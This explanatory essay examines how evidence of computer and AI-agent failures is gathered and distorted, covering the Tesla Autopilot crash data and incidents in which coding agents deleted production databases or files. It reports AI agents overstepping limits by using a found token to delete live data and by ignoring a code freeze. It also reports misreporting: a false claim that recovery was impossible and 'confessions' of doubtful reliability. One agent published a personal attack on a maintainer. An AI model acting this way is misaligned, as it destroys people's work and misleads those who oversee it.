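Mason's *The presumption that computers are reliable* says that, in principle, a defendant needs little evidence to rebut the presumption. The party relying on the document must then prove that it is reliable, beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial. But the defendant first has to find a reason to doubt the computer, and the company that runs it usually holds the error reports. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, points out that people who dispute a payment with their bank can face the same problem.

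In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the rule in England and Wales that computer evidence is presumed reliable (*Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). The rule was still in place on 10 March 2026, when Lord Beamish complained in the House of Lords about "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). He asked the minister to look at the rules for civil cases as well as criminal ones.

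A better rule about faulty computers would not help when people misread accurate records. For example, a database log might list a developer because an agent used the developer's password. An employer could prove that the database was working correctly and still blame the developer for what the agent did.

### When the manufacturer holds the crash data

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked car at about 60 mph (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. McGee said he had dropped his phone and was looking for it. Tesla blamed him alone, while the victims' side argued that Autopilot was also at fault.

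McGee could not answer that question because he had been looking away from the road and could not see what the software was doing. The car's data could help. Philip Koopman, an engineer with no direct knowledge of the case, said in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a crashed Tesla "phones home" with details such as whether Autopilot was on.

Electrek (2025), which is strongly critical of Tesla, used the trial transcript to reconstruct what happened to the crash data. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a file of video and other readings and then deleted its own copy. Police and the victims' lawyers spent years trying to get the data. The lawyers eventually hired a hacker, who found it on a chip from the car. According to The Spokesman-Review, Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

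The parties disagreed about why the data had been missing. An expert for the victims told jurors that Tesla had deleted data from the car after the crash (Bolado, 2025, *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car*). In a recorded deposition, a Tesla software engineer could not explain how Autopilot data had been permanently deleted or moved (Bolado, 2025, *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial*). A car may delete a file after uploading it only to free space, so the deletion is weak evidence of a cover-up. It is harder to excuse a company for holding the file and leaving investigators to believe that it doesn't exist.

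In August 2025, the jury put two thirds of the blame on McGee and one third on Tesla, and ordered the company to pay $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The jurors could consider the file only because part of the record had survived on a chip that Tesla did not control. The verdict doesn't prove that anyone hid data on purpose.

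## Public accounts of failures by AI agents

The public usually learns of an AI agent's failure from its operator's social media post, which often includes the agent's explanation, and then from people who retell the post. Most failures never reach a court or an accident investigator. The best-known cases from 2025 and 2026 are not typical, but so many people examined them that the origin of many details is fairly clear.

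### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 25 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that an agent had deleted the company's live database the day before. His post had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

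In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane writes that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it found mismatched login details and set out to fix them by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token, which works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file. It used the token to send Railway, the company that hosted the data, a command to delete the volume, which held the live database and its backups. Crane asked the agent why it had done this and published the reply as a "written confession".

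Railway's version came soon afterwards from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

| Question | Crane | The agent's reply | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| What deleted the data? | One request to Railway's API | A deletion that it guessed would affect only staging | A valid request that its API carried out at once |
| Whose token was it? | His own, made for managing web addresses | Not mentioned | The customer's, stored on the customer's machine |
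| Could the token have been narrower? | No, every token had full power | Not mentioned | Yes, but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious |
| What happened to the backups? | Gone, except for a copy three months old | Not mentioned | They looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies off-site |
| Was the data lost? | Three months of bookings were gone | Not mentioned | No, Railway recovered all of it |

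Railway confirmed the central event, which is good evidence because Railway runs the system that received the request. It also had to acknowledge the embarrassing fact that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its dashboard but no time to undo one made through its API. The command printed in Railway's post adds no further evidence, since Abdelwahab was quoting Crane. Neither account explains how anyone measured the nine seconds reported in many headlines.

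Crane accurately described what he could see, but some of what he inferred from it was wrong. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and after 30 hours the company still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. He restored the old copy and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Leib reports that Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered. His confirmation is convincing because it removed the most serious part of his own complaint against Railway.

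Crane was also wrong that nobody could restrict a token to one environment, since Railway's project tokens allow this. But he needed a token that could change web addresses and do nothing else, and Abdelwahab describes no ordinary token like that. Crane was writing in the middle of a crisis, and he contradicts himself in one place. He quotes a reply from Railway's chief executive, then complains that the chief executive had not personally responded in public, though Crane may have meant a fuller response.

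### What a confession is worth

Crane treated the agent's reply as testimony. "This is the agent on the record, in writing," he wrote. People have reason to believe a human confession because few of us would face the consequences of admitting to serious misconduct we didn't commit. An agent faces no such consequences. Anyone who asks an agent "why did you do it?" also assumes that it did, and a model can produce a plausible answer from the text in its context, which includes the command, the rules and the accusation.

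In a hypothetical example, an accused agent accepts the blame in 95% of cases where it caused the damage and in 60% of cases where something else did. A confession is then only about 1.6 times as likely when it is true as when it is false, so it would raise a 50% estimate that the agent was responsible to about 61%.

Some parts of the PocketOS confession are easier to verify than others. Crane says the rules it quotes match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's, which anyone with both texts could check. No record can confirm that the agent "guessed" the deletion would stay within staging. The confession also claims too much, because one of the rules it quotes forbids destructive commands to git, the program that manages a project's version history, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The agent plainly acted against the spirit of that rule, and the other quoted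 rule, against guessing, did apply. But Crane shortens the first rule to a ban on "destructive operations", and *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes a safeguard against "destructive" or "irreversible" actions. Both descriptions omit the word "git". A company would want to know whether its agent ignored an explicit ban or had no ban that covered the case, because the two problems need different fixes.

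The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* warned readers to be skeptical of the details because the chatbot had reported some of them itself. The same caution applies to Railway's explanation that the agent decided deletion was "a reasonable step". Railway could see the request arrive, but nothing in its post suggests that it had seen the agent's session. Its explanation probably came from Crane's post, and therefore from the agent, so it isn't independent evidence of the agent's motive.

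An agent's account of a failure can be useful when it points to evidence that other people can read. Willison (2025) quoted Claude's explanation of how Claude Code had wiped most of a user's Mac. In the user's log, Claude identified a command that deleted three project folders and also "~/", the user's entire home folder. Anyone who knows the notation can see that this command would be disastrous.

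Saw_Moe's complaint on a Google developer forum, *Claude deleted my one week work!*, is at the other extreme. After the title, it contains only the words "Here is what it admitted" and the agent's pasted reply, in which the agent says a delete command "went rogue". Delete commands don't act on their own, so the agent may have given it the wrong folder, or the command may have followed a link. The user includes no observations of their own that would help establish what happened.

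### The agent that called recovery impossible

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose service writes and runs software for its users. The agent deleted a database of business contacts during a freeze he had declared on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then "admitted" to panicking and ignoring his instructions. The agent also stated that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds". Lemkin had been working with it for nine days, according to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, so "months of work" was an exaggeration unless some of the contacts were older than the app.

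A worse error followed. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent told him Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that every version of the database had been destroyed. Both statements were false, and the rollback worked when he tried it. The Stack points out that, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback also reverses database changes, and notes that Lemkin seemed to believe the agent.

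By then the false statement, which a language model had made up, had reached the news in two steps. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* introduces one of Lemkin's angry remarks with the words "With no ability to roll back the changes". The reporter states this as fact, without mentioning the agent, shortly before quoting the chief executive, Amjad Masad, on Replit's backups.

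People naturally use a company's name for its product, but readers then can't tell whether an employee or a chatbot gave an answer. Lemkin himself wrote that "Replit assured me", which sounds as if a member of staff had looked into it. In the AI Incident Database's account, Replit likewise advised him that he could not restore the data.

Masad confirmed the main complaint. He wrote that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and called this unacceptable. Lemkin was right about the deletion but, for a while, wrong about whether it was permanent. He found out by testing the agent's claim that the data was unrecoverable. A user who believed the agent might have rebuilt the database by hand and sincerely kept repeating that claim to others.

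### Chatbots and false memories

Lemkin remembered that the claim had come from Replit, but experiments suggest that a conversation with a chatbot can also change what people remember seeing themselves.

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Some of them then answered questions from a chatbot built on a language model. Five of the 25 questions were misleading, and one of these implied that the robbers had come by car, when they had arrived on foot. If a participant went along with the false detail, the chatbot agreed and elaborated. The chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition, and about 1.7 times as many as a survey form with misleading questions. A week later, the participants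 who had used the chatbot had just as many false memories.

In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Some then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, and in some groups the summary or the chatbot introduced false details. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading conversation increased them further.

The researchers in both experiments designed the chatbots to mislead, so the results don't show how often an ordinary agent would have this effect. But many operators question the agent after a failure before they write anything down, and a fluent reply that mixes true and invented details could affect their memory in the same way. Nothing suggests that this happened to Crane or Lemkin, and both kept the agent's words, so other people could separate those words from the rest of the account.

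### Who counted the deleted files

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The story spread through TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The article's headline includes "allegedly", but its text says that this is "exactly what Claude Code just did". The Reddit post no longer exists.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechRadar, describes how a developer named Craig wanted an AI agent to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. For the last, the agent had to rebuild a test copy that contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere. While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed the junctions and deleted the originals. It then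 messaged Craig, telling him to stop and read because it had broken something.

InternetUA reports that about 55,550 files were deleted, of which about 7,300 were meant to be deleted and 48,218 were not. The figures are consistent with each other, but figures from a single count would be consistent even if the count were wrong. InternetUA does not say who did the counting. An independent check was possible, because the project's Git index survived and could still list thousands of missing files by name. But the agent itself reported the damage, and nobody counts 48,000 files by hand, so the numbers may well come from the agent or from a script it wrote. A script could have counted the files reliably, but a language model can also output a number as exact as 48,218 without having counted anything.

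Later articles can't settle this, because they have no other source. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* credits only TechRadar, drops the "allegedly" and presents the story as fact. The French article *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* is more careful, attributing the story to the developer and using the conditional, which French journalists use for claims they have not confirmed. The basic event is still quite believable, since following a link during a clean-up is a well-known way to delete the wrong files, but the exact count is less certain.

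### A good record and the wrong culprit

In a March 2026 GitHub report, another developer wrongly blamed Claude Code for resetting a project every ten minutes and erasing all edits not yet saved to the version history. The developer made this mistake despite having excellent records, including a project log that showed more than 95 resets at exact ten-minute intervals. The developer could also reproduce the problem by changing a file, waiting, and watching the change vanish.

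Other writers believed the report. Bob (2026), in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, called the evidence thorough and assured readers that Claude Code, not the developer's own code, was at fault. AIToolly's *Claude Code Bug Report* (2026) described the bug as confirmed.

The resets came from a separate tool that the developer had built and left running for a test, which reset the folder each time it checked for updates. The developer later posted a correction. Their description of the resets had been accurate, but the log recorded only when each one happened, not which program had ordered it. They had checked for other programs ten times a second, which is too slow to catch a quick command reliably. Closing Claude Code for ten minutes to see whether the resets continued would have been a better test.

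A programmer who investigated the report correctly wrote that Claude Code had no such command built in, but he was wrong to think the developer had probably asked Claude to run the reset on a timer. Some readers suspected, without offering proof, that Claude had written the bug report, which would make it a false confession.

### What changes in the retelling

Every retelling of the PocketOS story has an agent deleting the company's database. The details around that fact are less stable.

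Mallett wrongly writes that Anthropic operates Cursor, which is a separate company's product that was using Anthropic's model. A reader of that article would hold Anthropic responsible for Cursor's safeguards as well as for the model. Cape Argus (2026) reports that PocketOS used Cursor to help book cars for customers. This confuses the product PocketOS sells with the tool its developers used to write it, and makes the company sound far more reckless than it was.

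Other changes make the scene more vivid. The confession opens with "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", which Gizmodo sensibly takes to be an instruction the agent was quoting. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* says the agent "exclaimed" it, and ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, says that Cursor swore when Crane questioned it. ICAEW also says that Crane was monitoring the agent and could do nothing to stop it, but Crane's post doesn't say that he was watching. The added detail makes his account of the deletion seem firsthand, when he may have pieced it together afterwards.

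A September article, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), reports that the agent found a key to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, deleted the database, and then searched for the backups and deleted those too. Crane and Railway both say that it was a Railway token, and that a single request removed the database and made the backups disappear. Smith was interviewing the chief executive of a security company whose product monitors AWS keys, among other things, and the article explains how the product would have flagged this one. It is unclear whether Smith or the chief executive mistook the token for an AWS key, but the mistake makes the product seem more relevant to the incident.

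Some statements that are now wrong were probably true when first written. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a collection of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that mentions "significant data loss". The entry is dated 27 April, around the time PocketOS recovered data. A researcher who adds up losses from such entries would count that data as lost.

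### Operator, tool or vendor

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and put off discussing the model. Much of the public blamed Crane. Baba Aissa (2026) is headlined *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"). In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway customer, sungkhum, asked whether the company would change its system, and someone replied that people would be fine if they didn't leave a key in a random file "like this guy did".

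The claim that Crane was "entirely" to blame is hard to defend. Crane made a powerful token, kept it where the agent could read it, and had no recent backup outside Railway. But Railway changed its API within days so that the same request could no longer delete data immediately, and Tom's Hardware read Railway's blog post as admitting some culpability. Critics had a better point about Crane's complaint that the API never asked for confirmation, because an agent calling the API could simply confirm its own request. A narrower token, a delay before deletion or an agent that stopped to ask might each have prevented the outage, so knowing the causes isn't enough to decide how to divide the blame.

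Readers also judged the developer with the 48,000 files harshly, according to a bot that summarised the Reddit discussion. Much of the advice was to use Git, but the developer was already using it, and the agent had destroyed the stored history along with the files. The fair criticism is that the developer apparently had no copy on another machine.

In February 2026, Amazon disputed a Financial Times report that its own coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption the previous December to a service that cloud customers use to track their costs. The newspaper's sources said engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, not AI error", because someone had set up access permissions wrongly, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand.

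Both versions could be true. Wrong permissions explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, while the newspaper's sources were describing why it tried to. A person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show how likely a person would be to choose to do it. Amazon employed the operator and also sold the tool, so "user error" was the explanation less damaging to the company. Amazon also introduced mandatory peer review for changes to live systems, which suggests that it didn't attribute the problem to one careless engineer.

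The other dispute that month involved an operator nobody could identify. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, had rejected a code contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post attacking his character and motives. Days later, an anonymous person came forward as the agent's operator, called the project a social experiment, and said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it was published. They also released the agent's standing instructions, which included "Don't stand down".

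Shambaugh thought it more likely than not that the agent had acted without direct orders. The instructions give this some support, since they could plausibly lead to an angry post without anyone asking for one. But the operator chose what to release, could have edited it, and had an obvious reason to say that the agent acted alone. The operator was anonymous and so had little reputation to protect, but this also meant there was no identifiable person to ask for the full session logs. Even if the account is accurate, the operator contributed to the post by telling the agent never to back down and then no longer reading its output.

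Research on blame gives some reason to expect the public's reaction to Crane. Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made an error, participants mostly blamed that one. When both made errors, they blamed the machine less. PocketOS looks like a case in which both made errors, although the study was about cars, not coding agents.

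They were also judging strangers, while operators have to judge themselves. In *Are computers scapegoats?* (1998), Moon and Nass had people work on a task with a computer whose messages suggested a personality. People were less inclined to blame the computer for failure, and more willing to credit it for success, when its personality resembled their own. The computer was far simpler than an agent, so this only hints that a developer who likes working with a friendly agent may judge it less harshly than one who finds it irritating.

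In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish worries that blame for failures of automated systems falls too heavily on the human operator. She compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the system and the reputation of the people who built it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which operators struggled with systems that gave them confusing information and then received much of the blame.

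Elish writes about people who had limited control over what the system did, and operators of AI agents vary widely in how much control they have. Crane could have kept the token somewhere else, but he could not have added a delay to Railway's API. Craig had reportedly told the agent to leave the live files alone. A developer who clicks "yes" to a reset command has real control if the request names the live database, but very little if it shows only the name of a script.
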